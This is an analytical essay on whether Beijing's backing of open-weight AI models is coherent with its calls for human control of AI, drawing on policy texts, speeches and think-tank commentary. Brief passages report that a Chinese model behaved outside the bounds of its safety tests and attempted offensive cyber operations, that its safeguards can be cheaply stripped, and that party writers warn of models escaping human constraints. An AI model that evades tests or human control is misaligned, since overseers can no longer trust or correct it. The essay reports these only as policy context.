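# Western China analysts on whether Beijing's open-source and AI safety positions are coherent

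## China's two positions and what would make them coherent

China's government encourages its companies to publish powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models for anyone to download. It also calls for international cooperation to keep AI under human control. Western specialists on Chinese AI disagree about how these positions fit together. The question became more pressing in 2026, as the country's models drew close to the best American ones and Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

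Beijing's support for open-source AI seems to conflict with its position on AI safety because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or take the model down, but after publication it can do none of this. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on China's open models, explains that anyone with enough computing power can run the model outside the developer's service and adapt it. Some users will remove the built-in safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives this as its main reason for assessing a model's risks before publication. A state that wants both published weights and control therefore has to exercise that control before release, which means someone must test the model against a limit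 and have the authority to block publication.

### What the Chinese terms cover

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer may still keep the training data private, so many English-speaking specialists now avoid the older label "open source" for such models. Chinese speakers generally do not make the distinction, and officials use *kaiyuan* (开源) for models, datasets, developer tools and even research experience. Political texts often use the word in the slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放), which dates back to a 2017 national AI plan. The state has done a lot to support open-weight models, though Stanford HAI saw no guarantee that this support would last.

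The word *anquan* (安全) causes more confusion because it means both safety and security. In the official English text of a 2026 speech, China's leader Xi Jinping asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety" for the same Chinese sentence. An official who promises AI *anquan* may mean protection against a model that deceives its operators, a hacker with a good coding tool, or a faked video that sets off unrest.

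"Control" is also imprecise. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments from July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. AI safety researchers use "loss of control" (失控) for an AI system acting outside human control. Chinese authors also use the term for wider failures of state or social control.

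### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi stated both positions in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in his first in-person appearance at the annual World AI Conference. The official English version of the speech, Xi's *Full text* (2026), has four main points. Under openness, he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Under risk, he said governments should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays under human control. He also objected there to "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. The other two points covered cultural diversity and global governance through the United Nations. Near the end, he said governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

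Arcesati singled out that last phrase because she knows of no earlier case in which Xi applied it to AI specifically. He had warned of loss of control in January, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, but he was speaking of future technologies in general. She also noticed that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as how people use them. She is not convinced that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment, or whether an AI system behaves as its makers intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before, used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group still saw a subtle shift, because leaders used to leave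 safety to the end of their remarks and officials thought regulating applications was enough while Chinese models lagged.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the pairing of openness with control to a formula Xi used in 2014, that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. A central Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, so official policy is to pursue both despite an acknowledged tension between them.

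What Xi promised on openness is less clear. The *Wall Street Journal* and others took the speech as an endorsement of open-source models, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China likewise heard a reaffirmed commitment. But according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) The Strategist, Xi used the 2017 slogan and did not specifically mention open-source models. State media applied that slogan to cloud computing and datasets before ChatGPT appeared, and the state news agency Xinhua applied it to chip architecture in March 2026. The slogan is so loose that Beijing could ban publishing the strongest models without contradicting it. The chair of the governance meeting held alongside the conference recommended an open-source ecosystem but also asked governments to respect companies' own choices on matters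 such as intellectual property.

Webster agrees about the history, since the 2017 drafters could not have had large language models in mind. But he accepts that the phrase now refers to open weights, among other things. The vocabulary argument shows only that Xi left himself room. Companies still took the speech as a signal. Alibaba had kept the weights of its Qwen 3.7 model private, but two days after the speech it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open. The Strategist attributed this to Xi's call. Commercial motives may have mattered too, since Webster notes that Alibaba now wants a share of the revenue that outside firms earn by running its models.

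### The record of safety diplomacy

Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and China later promoted a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Chinese and American officials held talks on AI in May 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) recorded that one of China's seven most senior officials warned of unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association the following month.

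That summer Premier Li Qiang told the Shanghai conference that China would "actively promote" open-source AI and share its advances with developing countries, Seed Daily reported. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which launched a year later at the conference where Xi spoke. State media described it as an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). Schaefer regards it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies, and wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she would believe it was gaining ground.

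Talks with Washington restarted in May 2026, when Xi and President Trump agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described this as the end of a two-year freeze. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had backed putting AI on the agenda, arguing that people can misuse a model to catastrophic effect whether it was made in San Francisco or Shenzhen, though it granted that past talks had earned some skepticism. A session took place in September during a round of trade consultations, according to a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). MOFCOM also helps decide which technologies may leave China, since it administers the country's technology export controls together with the Ministry of Science and Technology.

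During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally agreed on the dialogue and added a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official statements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

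Beijing has agreed to talk and to set up a line for warnings, and it says that humans must stay in control, but it has not agreed to slow anything down. In the weeks before the summit, Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for pacing the development of the most capable models so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, as Dylan Welch recounts in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026). Trump also rejected it, and wrote that Beijing shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". In his July speech, Xi set no limit on capabilities and did not promise to hold back any model.

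Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, sees less of a paradox in Beijing's positions than there might seem to be. In Lee's account, Chinese officials mostly weigh speed against control, whereas Americans weigh it against safety. The officials' immediate worry is whether the spread of AI weakens the party's command of information and social order. Beijing can therefore reject a slowdown and still mean what it says about control, though Lee also asks whose control it would be. Before one of the 2026 summits, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. McGuire doubts Beijing's sincerity, but its positions could still be coherent, since a government can follow a consistent plan while using safety talk for advantage.

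The next round of the dialogue was due by November, and the leaders met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Before the meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he instead announced that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this commitment, but reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for lasting human control. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue,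 a joint text on AI or any exchange on testing before release, the item that bears most directly on open weights. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

### One strategy, competing interests or an unsettled balance

Conflicting aims can still form a coherent policy if somebody has decided where one gives way to the other. On the one-strategy reading, that decision has been made, and China's two positions serve a single plan in which open models win it users and influence abroad while safety diplomacy makes it a credible author of global rules. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* leans toward this reading and presents access to Chinese models as the main thing WAICO can offer its members. If this reading is right, Beijing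 should produce stable rules that combine the two aims, such as tiered governance, under which ordinary models are released freely, frontier models are reviewed and the most sensitive stay in China. Different ministries should describe the limit in the same terms, and it should hold even when a popular model from a favored company exceeds it.

On the competing-interests reading, the positions on openness and safety come from different ministries, experts and companies, each with its own aims. Lee sees the state security and internet-content authorities as favoring control and the planning and industry ministries as favoring speed, but concedes that the camps overlap and that all of them answer to the party leadership. If this reading is right, we would expect documents to conflict and the strictness of rules to depend on who drafted them.

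Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided where one should yield to the other. Chinese officials could stop a company from publishing weights, by law or by other means, but they did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3. He concludes that they cannot have thought the risks unacceptable, even though American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

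Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Chinese officials' minds, because surveillance already makes it hard to reach a mass audience in China unnoticed, and the strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. A growing cyber threat to Chinese systems or proof that AI can help design a new pathogen could change their minds, though they might respond to either with safeguards short of a ban. They may also think they have time, since the leading open Chinese models trail the American ones by roughly six months and a new kind of accident should therefore happen in America first.

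That comfort looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when, as Welch notes, Kimi K3, like several American models, was found acting outside the bounds of its safety tests. Silence is also ambiguous evidence, because officials who let a model through may have judged it safe enough, or no office may have had the job of judging it, which would fit the competing-interests reading just as well. The unsettled-balance reading is better supported if officials decide case by case, for example by giving companies private instructions, holding back one model while allowing the release of a similar one, or leaving the threshold blank in regulations.

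These predictions overlap, because a government split between ministries will look undecided from outside, and a single strategy whose rules are still in draft will look improvised. Xi's speech is compatible with all these explanations, so written rules are better evidence. If ministries agree with one another but still don't specify the limit, Beijing probably hasn't settled the balance between openness and safety. If they set conflicting limits, their interests probably conflict too. A shared limit that lasts would suggest a single strategy.

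The analysts who debate this question draw on different sources. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, at the Carnegie Endowment, rely on Chinese policy documents and on conversations with people who know how officials write them. Sheehan thinks openness has too many political advantages for the party to drop it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, including much that never goes through a ministry. Webster edits DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy, and draws on talks with Chinese experts. Western analysts also rely on English-language briefs from Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Its *AI Safety in China* (2026) shows that Concordia AI tracks policy and also tests models, using a platform that monitors frontier risks.

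Analysts at Jamestown read party and state texts closely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) also publishes translations of such texts, and RAND has studied how quickly Chinese models spread abroad. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Kyle Chan of Brookings follows the companies and their place in the rivalry with America. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) examines the models' capabilities and reported government moves to restrict them. CNAS (2026) expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier.

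## The case that openness and safety serve one strategy

Sunny Cheung and Shijie Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in August 2026, make the fullest case that Beijing's support for open weights is part of a plan with room for safety. They argue that China is short of computing power, so its developers gain by building on one another's work. Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their products to a popular model. Cheap models attract users abroad, which gives Beijing influence over how other countries govern AI. Rules on which models companies may publish would deal with the remaining danger.

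### From scarce chips to foreign users

The argument starts from China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5 percent of America's computing power, which puts it two years behind. This is one founder's estimate, which Cheung and Wang take from a text posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. That comparison comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, and Luong took it from Bloomberg Intelligence. A footnote in the same paper gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China. With that figure, the gap would still be wide, but the ratio would fall from about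 nine to one to less than four to one.

Open release helps with the shortage in two ways. First, it spreads the cost of research. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites the technology writer Kevin Xu, who argues that Chinese labs save money by starting from each other's published models, whereas closed American labs each pay for the same groundwork. For example, DeepSeek popularized a large-scale version of mixture of experts, a design that needs less computing because it uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Luong says the design is now standard among the leading models.

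The second is that other companies can run the model for users on their own computers. Moonshot AI, the startup behind Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the magazine that publishing the weights lets a company use computing capacity that others have already paid for. He thinks the shortage makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

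Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that this second benefit matters much. If companies published models to avoid the cost of serving users, those with the least hardware should publish the most, but Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and is its most prolific publisher. Meta also published its models without facing export controls. This is a good objection if one counts all models, but it is weaker for flagships, where the pattern by 2025 was roughly what one would expect from a hardware shortage. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), all short of hardware, were publishing their flagships, while Alibaba was selling access to its strongest model and ByteDance, another giant, kept its Doubao models closed.

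The chip argument concerns Nvidia's lead, which rests partly on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Liang said Chinese products are quickly eroding this advantage, though factories can't make enough of them and matching one Nvidia chip takes four from Huawei. Once a model's weights are public, any Chinese chipmaker can adapt its products to run that model well. Washington can restrict the chips, but Cheung and Wang point out that no law lets it restrict published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licenses for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

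The evidence that foreigners use Chinese models is strong, though nobody can measure the use exactly. Cheung and Wang cite more than 100,000 derivatives, or adapted versions, of Alibaba's Qwen uploaded to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Luong gives the same number in a March 2026 paper. By August, Kotasthane and colleagues put it at over 200,000, and growth probably explains at least some of the difference. They also cite a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which the share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. Stanford HAI cautions that no central source records what happens to a model after someone downloads it.

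It is harder to show that use brings influence. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. They compare the new World AI Cooperation Organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which Beijing offered developing countries finance before anyone else proposed an alternative. But they give no example of a country that changed its AI rules after adopting a Chinese model. A downloaded model keeps working even if its user rejects Beijing's proposals. Influence seems more likely where a Chinese company also runs the servers. Huawei, for example, markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other parts of the continent, according to Stanford HAI.

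### Why Beijing can count openness as security

This explains why Beijing might like open weights, but not how it reconciles them with its wish for control. Cheung and Wang answer that Beijing's idea of security includes sovereignty and development. They cite a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. There, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that weights cannot be recalled once published, but also described them as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

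On this reasoning, a ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system, and may lose access whenever the supplier chooses. A closed model from a Chinese company would keep the data in China and let the ministry inspect the system, but the company could still cut off access. If the ministry holds the weights, it can run the model offline, train it further on classified data, and keep it for good. Chinese officials seem to value this. Stanford HAI cites a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had built localized versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

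This argument rebuts the charge that open weights and *anquan* are simply opposites, since a supply that no foreigner can cut off is security in the ordinary Chinese sense of the word. But it does not explain why the weights should be published, because a Chinese bank, army unit or chipmaker only has to possess them and could get them under a private contract. To explain publication, Cheung and Wang have to rely on shared development and foreign influence. Possessing the weights also does not protect against misuse by others who hold them, or against a model that escapes its operators' control.

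On misuse, Cheung and Wang report a senior Zhipu engineer's view that publication changes little. The engineer argues that most people lack the hardware to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has stronger models. Some evidence from later in 2026 counts against this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model. It also cited public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The committees' chairs want Americans to stop relying on Chinese models, so they have a motive to stress such cases. Still,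 break-ins like these don't require a data center, and nothing about the method limits it to Korean banks.

### Chen Bing's three tiers

Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to handle the remaining risk through tiered governance. At the same roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file basic and general-purpose open-source technology with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Developers would in principle keep core technology that bears on national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

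This was a scholar's proposal, made at an event hosted by a court. Other Chinese academics have argued for something similar, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI. Huang Li, whose research had major state funding, goes further and wants a list of models that nobody may publish, covering any whose weights could help someone make components of a biological or chemical weapon or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. Cheung and Wang read these signs of growing support as Beijing "converging" on the approach, though they grant that it had not reached legislation.

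Tiers would settle in advance which models should not be fully open, but someone has to define each tier. The proposal, as Cheung and Wang report it, doesn't explain how to tell a frontier model from a core one. Huang's test is clearer but very strict. A model that is good at programming will usually also be good at finding security holes, so the list, read literally, would cover many of China's best models. Those releases also attract the most attention abroad, so under a strict limit Beijing would lose some of the influence the strategy is supposed to bring.

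Kotasthane and colleagues suggest ways to reduce that drawback. Companies could sell access to a new model immediately and publish its weights six months later, require a commercial license for using the largest models outside China, or publish a model without the parts that let it act on its own. Members of Chinese-led bodies might get technical help that others don't. A government could present any of these as a safety measure, and all of them would also make money or win favors.

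### What drives open release, according to other analysts

Most of the Washington research on Chinese open models is about competition with the United States. In the RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) see China as seeking influence by spreading its technology and infrastructure. They compare the two countries' AI action plans, which both call for open models, and recommend that Washington support American open models more strongly. In the abstract, they treat national security as one dimension of the rivalry and do not mention safety. Owen Daniels had already described releasing powerful open models as an "overlooked soft power strategy" in War on the Rocks.

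Chan attributes the spread of the models to price and flexibility. In a July 2026 talk for Brookings, he estimated that users get something like 90 percent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost, and said they can adapt the model to their own data. He mentions a Chinese "open source strategy", but he is discussing how Chinese companies catch up in adoption, and he doesn't address Beijing's position on safety. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) of CSIS likewise frames the issue as a contest in which America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

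These analysts lend support to the first half of the one-strategy reading, which concerns users and influence, but little to the second half. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) comes closer, since it describes help for developing countries and human control over AI as parts of one Chinese vision of governance. But Beijing could include both aims in one vision without having worked out what to do when they conflict.

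Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that when a technology is as broadly useful as electricity, the country that spreads it most widely through its own economy gains the most power, even if a rival leads in inventing it. Spreading it, he says, depends most on having many ordinary engineers who can put it to work. On this view, a cheap model that thousands of Chinese factories can adapt may be worth more than a slightly better one that few can afford. Luong describes a similar process, in which open models spread through factories and robots, and the data from that use improve the models.

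Ding's theory gives less support to the argument about foreign users, because it concerns how technology spreads within a country's own economy. If American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, his theory implies that the American economy benefits. The theory also does not address whether Beijing's open models are compatible with its safety diplomacy.

### Did Beijing plan it?

Chinese companies had reasons of their own to publish their models. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview quoted by the Jamestown Foundation that the company had seen it could become famous by publishing and still earn money from its API, the paid connection to a model on its own servers. Li also said American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu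 had to be open to enter that market.

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was blunter in March 2024, when his models were still closed. He said that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, whereas laggards might do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang called the decision a mix of belief and market tactics, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. If he still holds his 2024 view, success could make Moonshot less open.

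Alibaba's record shows how far a company can move while official policy stays the same. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba had kept the weights of every Max model private since that line began in January 2025, whereas the same outlet's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the closing of top-tier Qwen models to late 2025. The two accounts probably differ because Alibaba published Qwen3 in sizes up to 235 billion parameters in spring 2025, then placed a closed trillion-parameter model, Qwen3-Max, above them later that year. The smaller models stayed open. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-Max became the first Max model with downloadable weights.

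Even that release was partial. The public version handles only text, while paying customers can also use images and video. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year by offering the model as a service or building coding assistants on it need a separate license. Chinese media had reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who were more concerned about API revenue. It is unclear why Alibaba decided to release the model. Xi's speech may have helped, but Alibaba also risked losing developers to Kimi K3, which had just appeared.

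China's open-model industry does not look like the product of one plan. Stanford HAI counts more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open models, including startups, large companies and university labs, with different ways of making money. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a high-level symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. The government has mostly supported open models by providing things such as trained engineers and computing infrastructure, rather than by subsidizing developers directly.

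The spread of Chinese models suits Beijing, but that doesn't mean Beijing arranged it. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", and points to a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The instruction shows that the government wants Chinese models to spread, but not who caused the spread. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity. Kotasthane and colleagues nonetheless quote Luong's paper as concluding that the approach is "a coherent doctrine".

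The best reply is that a strategy does not have to start in government. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that Beijing may have recognized the political value of an open-source trend it did not start, and then promoted it. This fits the order of events well. It also explains why ByteDance can keep its models closed while Xi praises openness, since the state encourages open release but does not require it.

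But the reply covers only openness. A government that adopts a commercial trend because it is useful still has to decide when the trend becomes too dangerous. Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions to begin around late 2028, once a few large companies dominate the Chinese market, foreign customers find it hard to leave, and further free releases do little to lower American prices. They list security among the pressures on Beijing, but all three conditions are commercial. Restrictions that followed this timetable would be evidence of a strategy for market power. For safety to be part of the strategy, Beijing would have to hold back a dangerous model while publishing it was still good for business.

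## The case that the positions come from different interests

Supporters of the competing-interests reading suspect that no official in Beijing has both a reason to object to a profitable model on safety grounds and the power to hold it back. Scientists and standards experts write most of the warnings about AI, while companies and economic ministries want the models to spread. A text that includes both aims may simply list what each contributor asked for. The most useful evidence comes from Sheehan's work at Carnegie, although he set out to explain how China makes AI rules in general, not why it supports open models.

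### How an AI rule gets made

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is an event that seems to need a response, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. In the second, party ideology and Xi's stated priorities determine whether the event counts as a problem and which solutions are ruled out. In the third, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and in the fourth, party and state bodies turn some of their ideas into rules. A proposal can move back and forth between these layers several times.

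The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the first round of AI rules. It took its concerns to the party's Central Committee and, once the committee approved them for regulation, drafted the rules, often with experts from institutes under other ministries. It then had other ministries co-sign the rules, which gave them a stake in enforcement. The Ministry of Science and Technology had been prominent in the 2017 AI plan but signed neither of the first two major regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

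People outside the government changed what these rules covered. The regulation on recommendation algorithms began with the party's worry about Toutiao, a news app whose software chose which stories people saw. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) shows how it came to protect delivery workers too, after a magazine article about the algorithms that set their routes and deadlines caused a public outcry. The technology company Tencent popularized the bland term "deep synthesis", which regulators then used instead of "deepfakes".

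The clearest case of regulators softening a rule came in 2023. In April the CAC, acting alone, published draft rules for generative AI that required both training data and answers to be "true and accurate", a standard that no chatbot could reliably meet. Scholars, companies and officials argued over the draft, and the final version in July was much less restrictive.

It is hard to tell whose pressure mattered. Companies had lobbied, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) connects the change to the party's desire for growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which the balance between control and growth shifts with Beijing's view of its own technology and economy. If so, a single leadership that changes its mind could produce the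 same policy reversals as two ministries with opposing interests.

Xi can override the whole process. He personally decided to cancel the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate. Sheehan saw no sign of such intervention in the early AI rules, since state media did not credit Xi with directing them and the rules lacked his usual uncompromising style. But those rules mostly concerned online content, and Xi has since given a major speech on AI. Mid-level officials and professors may have less room to shape policy on the country's most powerful models.

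### The internet regulator's experts on open models

In September 2025, TC260 and CNCERT-CC, two bodies under the CAC, released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 is a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC is the national computer emergency response center. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the contributors also included government-linked technical institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

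The framework is not binding, but such documents can quickly become rules. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version of the framework. Some of those standards, which cover labeling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

Sheehan and Singer call the document the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The drafters worry that a flaw in a popular base model will spread to the products built on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". They propose stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The proposal also doesn't address criminal use.

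The document also calls for humans to keep the final say over AI systems at critical stages, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. Only the advice on training data would do much to make a published model safer, since the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. The proposed grading system, which ranks AI by its level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it, has a similar weakness. A company that publishes weights can measure the first but can only guess at the other two.

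The regulator's experts therefore recognized the danger of open models without proposing any restriction on their release. Competing interests could explain this, since Alibaba, a contributor, was also China's most prolific publisher of open models. But Sheehan and Singer don't report that Alibaba or anyone else asked for weaker wording. The drafters may instead have had no good technical answer, a problem regulators elsewhere also face.

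Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly meant for a domestic audience, although it has an official English translation and its drafters present the first version as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. If it were mainly meant for foreigners, its warnings would be weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe. The CAC released version 2.0 during its own Cybersecurity Week. At the UN General Assembly a week later, China instead promoted an initiative on spreading AI through the economy. One would expect the reverse if Beijing talked about danger only to impress other governments.

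### The scientists and their institute

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) traces Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to scientists such as Wen Gao, who directs a major AI lab and has lectured the Politburo on AI. In 2021 Gao and his coauthors wrote that if a system improved itself until it far surpassed humans, the default outcome would be catastrophic. The same year, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words two years later.

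In July 2024, the party's leaders went further and called for a system to oversee AI safety. They placed the call in a passage on disasters, unsafe food and drugs, and biosecurity. Sheehan concluded from this that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public rather than politically sensitive content, although official commentaries left the exact risks unclear. He also thought the leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. He and others in the field often heard policy advisers quote the party slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

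The scientists gained a formal platform in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its best-known backers are Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would certainly be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Singer and colleagues think that several of these experts are genuinely worried about such outcomes.

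CnAISDA calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries, but its domestic role is much smaller than theirs. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it represented China in international discussions and advised the government. It did not seem set up to test models itself, although some of its members did so separately. Its leaders said they had the government's support, which the researchers found credible, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. The association's phone number and address were both at Tsinghua University.

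The structure of China's AI safety institute may reflect rivalry between institutions. During 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent it. The government avoided choosing a winner by joining existing institutions in a network. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and, more surprisingly, a research center for the information industry that had done little on AI policy abroad. Singer and colleagues suggest that this center may be there to represent development interests. The network's name also varies by audience, with safety before development in English and development before safety in Chinese.

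CnAISDA is probably the best structural evidence for the competing-interests reading. As of 2025, the people who spoke for China abroad about catastrophic risk had no visible power to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. But this arrangement might also reflect a single strategy. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to get a place in global discussions. A body with prestige abroad and no authority at home would serve that purpose without slowing any company down.

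Concordia AI also comes from this field, and has convened discussions of AI safety in China. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Concordia AI can presumably follow Chinese debates more closely than most people in Washington. But it specializes in safety, so it will tend to give the subject more space than Chinese officials do, and it has good reason to be discreet about quarrels between ministries because it works in Beijing.

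### A warning in the party's theory journal

The most striking official language came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans don't expect, and might even threaten human survival.

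According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. But the sentence was probably deliberate, because eleven days later the journal's website ran a shorter article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), that repeated the warning word for word.

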